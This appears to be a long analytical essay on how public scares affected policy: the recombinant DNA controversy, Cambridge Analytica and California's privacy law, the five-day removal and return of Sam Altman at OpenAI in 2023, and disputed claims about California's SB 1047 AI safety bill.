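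Critics reasonably complained about the order of events. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Chira that NIH was weakening its rules without scientific criteria and had no programme to assess the risk. King ignored the Falmouth results, but Johnson's chronology partly supports him, since NIH published its plan for a risk assessment programme in April 1979, more than three months after it first relaxed the rules. The relaxation turned out to be justified. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) reported millions of experiments over twenty years with no documented harm to public health.

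### What the early warning cost and gained

Berg's letter led scientists to stop some of their experiments for about seven months, and strict rules slowed their work for another four years. Workers in one Harvard laboratory believed that the Cambridge moratorium had kept them from a discovery that a Californian group made in the spring of 1977. Berg spent much of the decade at hearings and council meetings, and told a senator that the experience had been "nightmarish and disastrous". James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, called himself a jackass for signing the 1974 letter.

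In return, the scientists largely wrote their own rules. Officials could loosen guidelines as the evidence came in, whereas loosening a statute would have required another vote of Congress. Berg and Singer credit the scientists' openness with helping to avoid a restrictive national law. Berg and Singer had organised Asilomar, so they were hardly neutral, and the quarrel over preemption also helped prevent such a law. But if biologists had kept quiet about the possible danger and an outsider had discovered it, Congress would have had less reason to trust them with the rules.

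Scheffler has found that local rules had an unplanned benefit. Biotechnology companies that moved to the Boston area in the 1980s came to prefer towns with rules, because investors could see what a laboratory had to do and a frightened council was less likely to shut it down. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had passed such rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. The National Library of Medicine's history of the period states that none of the federal, state or local controls proposed in the 1970s became law. That is correct for Congress, but Cambridge did pass controls. Researchers have directly studied whether a false alarm weakens later warnings. In this case, scientists facing other uncertain technologies have continued to cite Asilomar as a model.

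### Cambridge Analytica and Facebook

On March 17, 2018, the *New York Times* and the London *Observer* reported, largely on the word of former employee Christopher Wylie, that Cambridge Analytica had harvested more than 50 million Facebook profiles. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had built a personality quiz that ran as a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook then let apps collect information about users' friends too. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica's parent group. Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people.

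Cambridge Analytica had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and boasted that it could work out voters' personalities and tailor messages to them. The narrative became that it had stolen people's data and used psychological profiles to swing the American election, and perhaps the British vote to leave the European Union. The *Guardian* had reported in December 2015 that the company was using Facebook data while working for Senator Ted Cruz, but the story faded. The 2018 story involved the same app, Kogan's, and the same Facebook rules, but by then Trump had won, Britain was leaving the EU, and a whistleblower was willing to appear on camera.

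Facebook's shares fell by about 7% on the next trading day. On April 10 and 11 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified for about ten hours before Senate and then House committees. Several senators plainly did not understand how Facebook made money. Congress passed no general privacy law in the two years that followed.

California moved much faster because Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had already drafted a privacy law in 2017 to put directly to the state's voters. He spent about $3 million on the campaign. Facebook, Google and several telecommunications companies each gave $200,000 to oppose it. Facebook withdrew its opposition during the week of Zuckerberg's testimony, and in May 2018 Mactaggart submitted more than 600,000 signatures, far more than he needed.

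He could withdraw the measure until June 28 and offered to do so if the legislature passed an acceptable law by then. Technology companies disliked both options but preferred a statute, because legislators could amend it much more easily than a measure passed by voters. On June 21 legislators put the compromise text into a stalled bill about internet providers. Both houses passed it unanimously on June 28, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it that day. The California Consumer Privacy Act gave residents the right to learn what personal information a business had collected about them, to have it deleted and to forbid its sale.

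The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, took until July 2019 to fine Facebook $5 billion for breaking a 2012 privacy order. The penalty was by far the largest the agency had imposed in a privacy case. The commissioners voted 3–2, and the two dissenters thought the settlement too lenient. Among other things, the FTC charged that Facebook had let users believe they could limit who saw their information, when apps used by their friends could still collect it. The case did not depend on whether Cambridge Analytica could change anyone's vote.

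### What the Information Commissioner found

Investigators working for Elizabeth Denham, who enforced Britain's data protection law as Information Commissioner, seized 42 computers, 31 servers and about 700 terabytes of data from Cambridge Analytica and its parent group. In October 2020 she reported to a parliamentary committee that she had found no evidence that the company took part in the referendum campaign on leaving the European Union, beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. Its methods were mostly well known and used widely available software. The company appeared to have exaggerated when it claimed to hold more than 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million American adults, and some of its staff had worried about the gap between its publicity and its work. She also found poor data security and signs that the company had planned to move data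 abroad to escape regulators.

Journalists treated Cambridge Analytica as sinister but still believed its sales pitch. The most frightening claims about its powers came from the company itself, which was trying to win clients, and its critics repeated them because a powerful villain made a better story.

Denham didn't test whether the company's advertising changed votes, so her letter can't show that it had no effect. Other research makes a large effect unlikely. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate. The best evidence for a large effect comes from shopping. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Sandra Matz and colleagues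 (2017) found that advertisements matched to people's personalities drew up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases. Critics replied that Facebook's software had chosen who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in more than the message they received. The results may also not apply to elections, because people switch cosmetics more readily than political parties.

### Distorted or only hastened

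The two corrections came at different stages of lawmaking. Curtiss and the Falmouth specialists reported while the DNA bills were still in Congress, and some of the original alarmists publicly changed their minds. Denham's letter came 27 months after Brown signed the California law, when few non-specialists were still paying attention. Congress also had no deadline in 1977, so a quarrel could hold up the bills until the fear had passed, whereas Mactaggart's deadline gave California's legislators a week.

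There is a good case that the scandal only hastened the privacy law. Mactaggart wrote his proposal before the scandal broke, and the Act's rights concern the collection and sale of data, which matter whether or not personality profiles can win elections. Legislators mentioned Cambridge Analytica in the Act's opening findings, where they wrote that tens of millions of people had had their data misused, a claim that Denham's letter did not refute.

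The argument that the scandal distorted policy rests mainly on the Act's content and the politics of the ballot. The scandal was about an app that took data from users' friends for a political consultancy. The right to forbid the sale of data, the Act's best-known remedy, would not obviously have stopped Facebook from giving the app that access, and the Act covers businesses but not political campaigns. Legislators had to start correcting its drafting within three months, and an economic assessment for the state's attorney general put the initial cost of compliance at up to $55 billion. The scandal may also have determined whether any law passed. The legislature had shelved an earlier version of the bill in 2017 after industry lobbying. Without the March reports, Facebook would probably have kept funding the opposition, and Mactaggart might have lost in November.

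The second argument shows that the scandal changed the balance of power, not that false beliefs changed the decision. If legislators had known in June 2018 what Denham knew in 2020, they would still have faced Mactaggart's signatures, his deadline and a real misuse of data, and they would probably have passed much the same law. The faults in its drafting came from the deadline, which left them a week to write it. The haste also helped the companies in one respect, since Mactaggart's version would have let consumers sue over any violation, while the Act allowed private lawsuits only over certain data breaches.

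In November 2020, a month after Denham's letter, 56% of California voters approved a stronger privacy law that Mactaggart had put on the ballot, with a new state agency to enforce it. Few voters are likely to have read the letter, so the result is weak evidence of what they would have thought of it, but by then support for the privacy law no longer depended on the news from March 2018.

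## The removal and return of Sam Altman, 2023

OpenAI's staff, investors and directors took five days to settle who would run the company, even less time than California took to pass its privacy law. Most of them did not learn during those days why the board had removed Altman.

OpenAI's unusual structure made the dismissal possible. A nonprofit controlled the business that sold ChatGPT, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits everyone. Microsoft had pledged up to $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Altman, company president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever held three of the six seats. The other three directors were outsiders who held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur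 Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) publicly gave one reason, that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman not consistently candid with the board. The directors offered no example. Microsoft's executives learned of the decision about a minute before the public. Many people assumed at first that Altman must have done something terrible, since boards rarely dismiss a successful founder so abruptly. By evening, Brockman and three senior researchers had resigned, and the headline of SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) had used the word "coup," which Altman's allies would repeat all weekend.

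On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the board's decision to remove Altman had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. The memo ruled out the most damaging explanation but gave no other. Investors were already pressing for Altman's return, and reporters learned that the directors were discussing it. Public attention shifted from what Altman had done to whether the board was competent.

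On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself wearing a visitor's badge. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the directors had made interim chief executive on Friday, had been trying to bring him back. The talks failed, and that night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

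On Monday the staff published a letter telling the board that its directors had "undermined our mission and company". They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (Reuters, in The Star, 2023) reported about 500 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023). Sutskever, who had apologised on X for his part in the dismissal, also signed.

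The directors held out for one more day. Under the agreement announced late on Tuesday, Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, both without seats on the board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Altman accepted an independent review. When OpenAI confirmed the new board the following week, Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and Altman told staff that the company had not lost any employees or customers.

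### The safety story

By then many people had concluded that directors driven by an ideology about dangerous AI had tried to wreck the world's leading AI company. This view had some basis. Bloomberg's anonymous sources, quoted by Fortune (2023), described a quarrel between Altman and Sutskever over how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit harm to the public. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider catastrophic risks from AI a top priority. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in *The Information* that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism might have set back the benefits of AI for the world.

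On November 22, the day after the deal, Reuters published a more dramatic version of the safety story. Its sources said that researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a powerful discovery, part of a project called Q*. A source told *The Verge* the same evening that the board had never received such a letter. The safety story spread even though two senior people at the company had already denied it on the record: Lightcap, and Shear, who wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

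The directors could have corrected it, but they said almost nothing. Part of the reason emerged in 2025, when Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that some of their most detailed evidence had come from Murati and that they felt unable to reveal this. Murati did not volunteer it either. Toner testified in 2026 that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in Altman's removal. Toner said Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out and did not realize how much that depended on her.

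Altman's side was much busier. *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that Altman had gathered advisers at home that weekend, including the communications consultant Chris Lehane, who urged him to be active on social media, and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, who sent a journalist unflattering information about the board. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". Kuran and Sunstein would call these people availability entrepreneurs.

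### What came out later

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the review, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, as it had said on November 17. The decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. The firm also found that the directors had rushed, had not warned the people whose support they would need, and had not let Altman respond to their concerns. It concluded that they had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board that month.

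These findings are hard to reconcile with the Q* story. They are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Taylor and Summers, who chose the firm, had joined the board under the deal that reinstated Altman. OpenAI also released only the summary, although many employees and executives had expected a written report.

In May 2024 Toner gave examples on a podcast of what the board had meant. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She added that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and handed over screenshots.

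The same month, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise the company and forbade them to mention the promise. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his equity had amounted to about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. *Vox* then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Six days after Piper's first article, OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing them from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

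In this case, publicity changed a company's conduct within a week, and the reported facts proved accurate. The disclosure is also relevant to the five days in November, because former employees who knew about Altman's conduct had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. The prevailing account had therefore faced less contradiction than it otherwise might have.

Sworn evidence came in spring 2026, when a court in Oakland, California, heard Elon Musk's claim that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. Toner said the directors acted because of "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, not a single incident. Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).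 RTÉ reported that he had spent about a year gathering the evidence.

Murati's testimony complicates WilmerHale's conclusion that safety played no part. She testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Together with Toner's remark about safety processes, this suggests that the directors' complaint was about honesty, and that some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety checks. It does not support the idea that they wanted to stop the company from building powerful AI.

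Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board, as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Most of the witnesses against him had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Murati and Sutskever now run competing companies. The memo is better evidence than the recollections because Sutskever wrote it before the scandal. In May the jury rejected Musk's lawsuit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, and Musk said he would appeal. The jurors were deciding whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the board.

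### Why nearly everyone signed

Many of the 747 people who signed probably did so because they had confidence in Altman. He had recruited a large part of the staff and led the company through its most successful year, and dozens of employees answered his posts that weekend with heart emojis.

OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned. Microsoft's offer to hire the employees made their threat to resign much less risky. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal Microsoft had done the legal work to set up a subsidiary for OpenAI's staff, and that it had estimated the cost of hiring them at nearly $25 billion. Employees who threatened to resign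 could therefore expect to keep a job and probably much of the value of their shares.

Others signed because they feared that the company would collapse. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had signed only because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care less about safety. Sutskever said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back. The fear was reasonable, since rivals were openly recruiting and customers were calling other suppliers. Each new signature also made a collapse more likely if the board refused.

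The pressure to conform must also have been strong. Colleagues could see who had signed, and anyone who hesitated on Monday afternoon knew that at least two thirds of the company had already done so. In December, *Business Insider* reported that some employees had felt pressured to sign and that few had wanted to work for Microsoft. Toner has said that many feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

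Sutskever and Murati are the closest test of whether employees would have signed the employee letter if they had known what the directors knew. They had supplied much of the case against Altman, and both signed. The company's survival mattered more to them than the board's complaint, even if the complaint was true. The rest of the staff never had to weigh the two. If the directors had published Sutskever's memo the day they fired Altman, some employees might have held back, and the board might have won a few more days. But the directors had also lost the support of Microsoft and the investors, who had their own reasons to want Altman back, so a better explanation alone would probably not have saved them.

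Shear at least asked for evidence of wrongdoing, threatening to resign unless the directors provided it, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

### What officials did

Few officials took a position during the five days, though France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wrote that Altman and his team were welcome in France. Regulators acted in the following weeks, mostly over competition. On December 8, 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority invited comments on whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. The same day, Bloomberg reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, was examining the relationship. In January 2024 the commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google's parent company to hand over information about their partnerships.

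The crisis had given the regulators a real reason to investigate, because Microsoft had helped reverse the board's most important decision in five days without having a seat on OpenAI's board. This was true whatever the directors' motives were, so the safety story did not distort the inquiries. The inquiries also changed little. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024 while regulators were still looking into the partnership, and in March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI and that it had no merger to investigate.

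Securities regulators took the board's claim that Altman had not been consistently candid with it more seriously than most commentators did. If the claim was true, he might not have been candid with investors either. By February 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reportedly examining whether OpenAI had misled investors, and federal prosecutors in New York had been asking about Altman's statements since November.

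None of these agencies was investigating whether OpenAI's models were safe or whether Altman had misrepresented the company's safety reviews. The agencies were not responsible for checking such reviews, and Toner did not make the allegation public until May 2024.

### Whether the crisis discredited AI safety

Khosla's complaint was an early version of a common claim, that the board's failure made concern about AI risk look fanatical. The claim was still current in March 2024, when an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group told CIO Dive that "adults are now running the company", contrasting them with the academics and technologists before them, who might have had "esoteric agendas". WilmerHale's summary, which found no safety motive for the removal, came out the same month.

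People who cared about safety did lose power inside OpenAI. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Sutskever left in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who had led a team with him on keeping future AI systems under human control. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up their team and, later that year, Campbell's. Commercial pressure might have led to these changes even without the crisis, but a board that included Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would have been better placed to object.

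Evidence that the crisis changed minds outside the company is much weaker. The Pew surveys mentioned earlier found no lasting shift in Americans' concern about AI. European negotiators were arguing that November over whether the AI Act should bind the most general models, which France, Germany and Italy wanted to leave to self-regulation. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the turmoil at OpenAI showed that Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders. The deal reached in December included binding rules for such models, but nobody can say how much the crisis contributed to that.

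Some people who worried about AI risk also concluded that voluntary governance by AI companies was inadequate. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work, told *Semafor* that the crisis had shown how fragile such governance was and that the world should not depend on it. Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies could not govern themselves under the pressure of profit and that governments had to step in. The board had been the best-known example of a company restraining itself, and its defeat weakened the case for relying on self-restraint more than it weakened the case for worrying about AI risk.

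The episode also differed from the false alarms that researchers study, in which people hear a warning that doesn't come true. OpenAI's directors had issued no warning about AI, so events could not prove them wrong about it. They did lose their reputation for competence, and critics extended that loss to AI safety, a cause the directors had not invoked.

The crisis brought OpenAI more scrutiny, though most of it came later, through the non-disparagement terms. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to drop such terms and protect staff who raise concerns about risk. The next month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged people from talking to regulators. In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit. Within two weeks, Fortune reported,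 a larger group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton publicly opposed the company's plan to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May 2025. In October, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let it restructure on conditions that included keeping a safety committee with the power to halt releases.

The new board set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline in March 2024, and a 2025 California law protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The departing employees who spoke up did more to bring about the law than the directors who dismissed Altman. Employees who raise safety concerns can still lose their jobs in disputed circumstances, as three OpenAI safety researchers did in October 2026.

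## California's SB 1047 and the claims made about it, 2024

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on February 7, 2024, eleven weeks after Altman's return to OpenAI. Although the bill's text was public, unlike the OpenAI directors' reasons for firing Altman, its opponents persuaded many people that it would do things it would not. Wiener's rebuttals were also partly wrong. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

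### What the bill required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to companies that spent more than $100 million training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In July 2024, Wiener said that no publicly released model had used that much computing. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's model of this size took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

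Before training, the developer would have to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would check its compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

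If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

Legislators amended the bill eight times between March 20 and July 3, and again in August, so a claim that was true of one version could be false of the next.

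### How the opposition grew

Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed the bill from the start, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The wider argument began on social media that spring, and on May 20 Wiener (2024) answered "a flurry of posts" with an open letter in which he called some of the concerns thoughtful and some of the information inaccurate. The posts had little effect on his colleagues in the state Senate, who passed the bill that month by 32 votes to 1.

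The opposition became much more effective once investors organised it, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup accelerator Y Combinator. In June, Y Combinator published a protest letter signed by about 140 AI startups. Y Combinator's head of public policy said in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) that the letter had come together in less than 48 hours. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

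### Jail for developers

Y Combinator's letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. At the time, the bill required a senior officer to certify the company's compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so an officer who honestly but wrongly judged a model to be safe would have committed no crime. Wiener (2024) made this point on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* and rightly called the claim a scare tactic.

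The claim was easy to believe, though. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, quoted a Senate committee's estimate that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on jailing more people for perjury. Some critics objected more carefully that an ambitious prosecutor might use the perjury clause against a company. Brookings replied in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) that prosecutors seldom charge perjury because intent is hard to prove.

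### Startups

The $100 million threshold excluded nearly every startup, but it was not in the original bill. That version counted only computing power, which gets cheaper every year, so smaller companies would eventually have crossed the line. Wiener had added the cost condition by June, which greatly weakened the objection that the bill would cover startups.

In August a16z claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings lists this among the misrepresentations of the bill, but it was literally true of the Legislature's July 3 text, the version then in print, which set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning and no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, so the rule would have affected few startups in the near term. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum.

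Y Combinator also said that companies outside California would escape the rules, which would encourage others to leave. That was false, because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, raised a better version of this worry in an August 7 letter to Wiener. She suggested that companies might not release models in California, as Meta had recently held some back from Europe (Lofgren, 2024). Wiener (2024) denied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that companies would move away but did not address models withheld from the state.

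### Downloadable models

Some developers publish their models so that anyone can download and modify them. Critics said the shutdown requirement, which they called a kill switch, would end this practice because developers can't turn off copies on other people's computers. Wiener replied on July 1 that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the requirement stopped applying once a model left the developer's possession.

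In early June 2024, SB 1047 had an explicit exception for openly licensed models, which MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes. A redraft two weeks later dropped the exception. Its new definition of a full shutdown covered modified versions "controlled by a developer", but it also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Read literally, this could include a model that thousands of strangers had already downloaded. Wiener plainly didn't intend that, and neither did the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which told open-source developers in its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), that they could "rest easy". Legislators corrected the wording in August.

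Liability was the more serious problem for open models. Under the July text, a developer remained responsible for unmodified copies of its model and for versions that others had lightly fine-tuned. According to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that publishing a dangerous model was careless in itself. Wiener correctly replied that negligence law already exposed developers to such lawsuits, but he went too far in writing that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open development. The bill would have discouraged companies from publishing models that could help cause mass casualties, which was part of its purpose. People who think such models should be freely available had good reason to oppose it.

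### Who would certify what

Other critics said the bill required the impossible. In the spring, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. This referred to an exemption in the early drafts, which gave lighter duties to developers that could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. Others could still train their models with safeguards. Legislators removed the exemption in June. The next drafts required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk and stated that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Researchers at Caltech still called the standard virtually impossible to meet.

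Developers would have certified their own compliance, and a new office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed the reports and published summaries. The state would not have certified any model as safe. A June provision came closest to state certification by having the division accredit private auditors, who would have issued certificates of compliance from 2028. The July 3 text kept the audits but dropped the accreditation.

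Lofgren's objection about the state of the science was sound, because nobody had standard tests that could reliably show whether a model might cause a catastrophe. But she weakened her case by writing that companies would have to adhere to federal guidance that did not exist, when the bill only required them to consider it. The bill's sponsors replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had issued guidance in July. In his own reply, Wiener acknowledged that this guidance was a draft, but argued that a legislature that waited for finished standards would never pass anything.

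Wiener also misdescribed an important part of his bill. He told the investors on July 1 that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. But the bill's text that month let the attorney general seek a financial penalty for a violation that had harmed nobody. It required actual harm or an imminent threat only for stronger remedies, such as an order to shut down a model.

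### The August amendments

In mid-August the Assembly's appropriations committee approved a much weaker version of the bill. The amendments removed the perjury clause, leaving only civil penalties, and dropped the planned Frontier Model Division. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard that probably demands less. Wiener said the changes had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders", as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported.

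Brookings concluded that false claims had probably contributed to the new standard of care, and legislators removed the perjury clause after months of warnings about jail. These are the clearest policy distortions in the episode, but they were small because perjury convictions were unlikely anyway. The most important change came instead from Anthropic, which asked legislators to stop the attorney general from suing before harm had occurred or was imminent. They agreed, which weakened the bill considerably, but the change reflected a real disagreement about when the state should step in.

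On August 21 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was "not certain of this" (Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024)). Even this qualified support drew a viral attack on the company. The newsletter From the New World opposed the bill and disliked Anthropic's position, but its *E/acc Cancel Culture?* compared the reaction to a "purity spiral", in which people win approval by persecuting others. The concessions did little to soften the opposition. The same newsletter's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* admitted that the bill had improved on criminal liability, then said its fines would still bankrupt any small company, though the bill covered no small companies.

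### Prominent names on both sides

Prominent AI researchers disagreed about the bill, so legislators could not simply defer to experts. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose new company had a16z among its investors.

Several opponents of the bill cited earlier opponents. Garrison Lovely traced the sequence in August in *Lies and deception*. Li wrote against the bill, and a group of California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, sent a letter opposing it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then cited both when she called the bill ill informed. OpenAI's letter of opposition soon cited Pelosi and the other representatives. Lovely supported the bill and wrote to discredit its critics, but the sequence looks like a small availability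 cascade. Pelosi also showed the Democrats who controlled both houses of the state legislature that they could oppose a Democratic bill on AI safety without breaking with their party.

Supporters also looked for endorsers who would help their case. Scott Alexander, a blogger who backed the bill, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Elon Musk's endorsement had excited him most, because nobody could dismiss Musk as a Democrat who wanted to overregulate industry.

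### Polls that gave opposite answers

Both sides cited surveys of Californian voters. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) came out in May, followed in July by the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. In August, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that most respondents with an opinion opposed the bill. In September, the institute and Dean Ball, a researcher who opposed the bill, wrote new questions together for *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

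| Poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Companies must test their most powerful systems and add safeguards; no opposing argument | 77% | not reported |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Safety tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | A new agency, heavy fines for small startups, jobs leaving California | 28% | 46% |
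| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | The main provisions, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

Rosenblatt asked people about a bill that might fine small startups tens of millions of dollars if they didn't carry out the orders of state bureaucrats. Only companies that had spent at least tens of millions on computing could be fined that much. Wiener told The American Prospect that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring", and he was right about the startups. The May poll erred the other way by not mentioning any costs.

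The September poll is the best of the four because each side had a reason to remove the other's loaded wording. Answers to its later questions suggest how much endorsements mattered. After respondents read the names of prominent supporters and opponents, including Pelosi, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. Among Democrats, 68% had supported the bill at first, but only 50% sided with its supporters after seeing the names. Zaller's work on elite cues would predict this drop, but the questions also differed in other ways, so the names may not account for all of it. Most respondents had probably not thought about the bill before the interview.

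### Why Newsom vetoed it

The Assembly passed the final bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of the bill's Wikipedia entry. Opposition in the Senate had grown since May.

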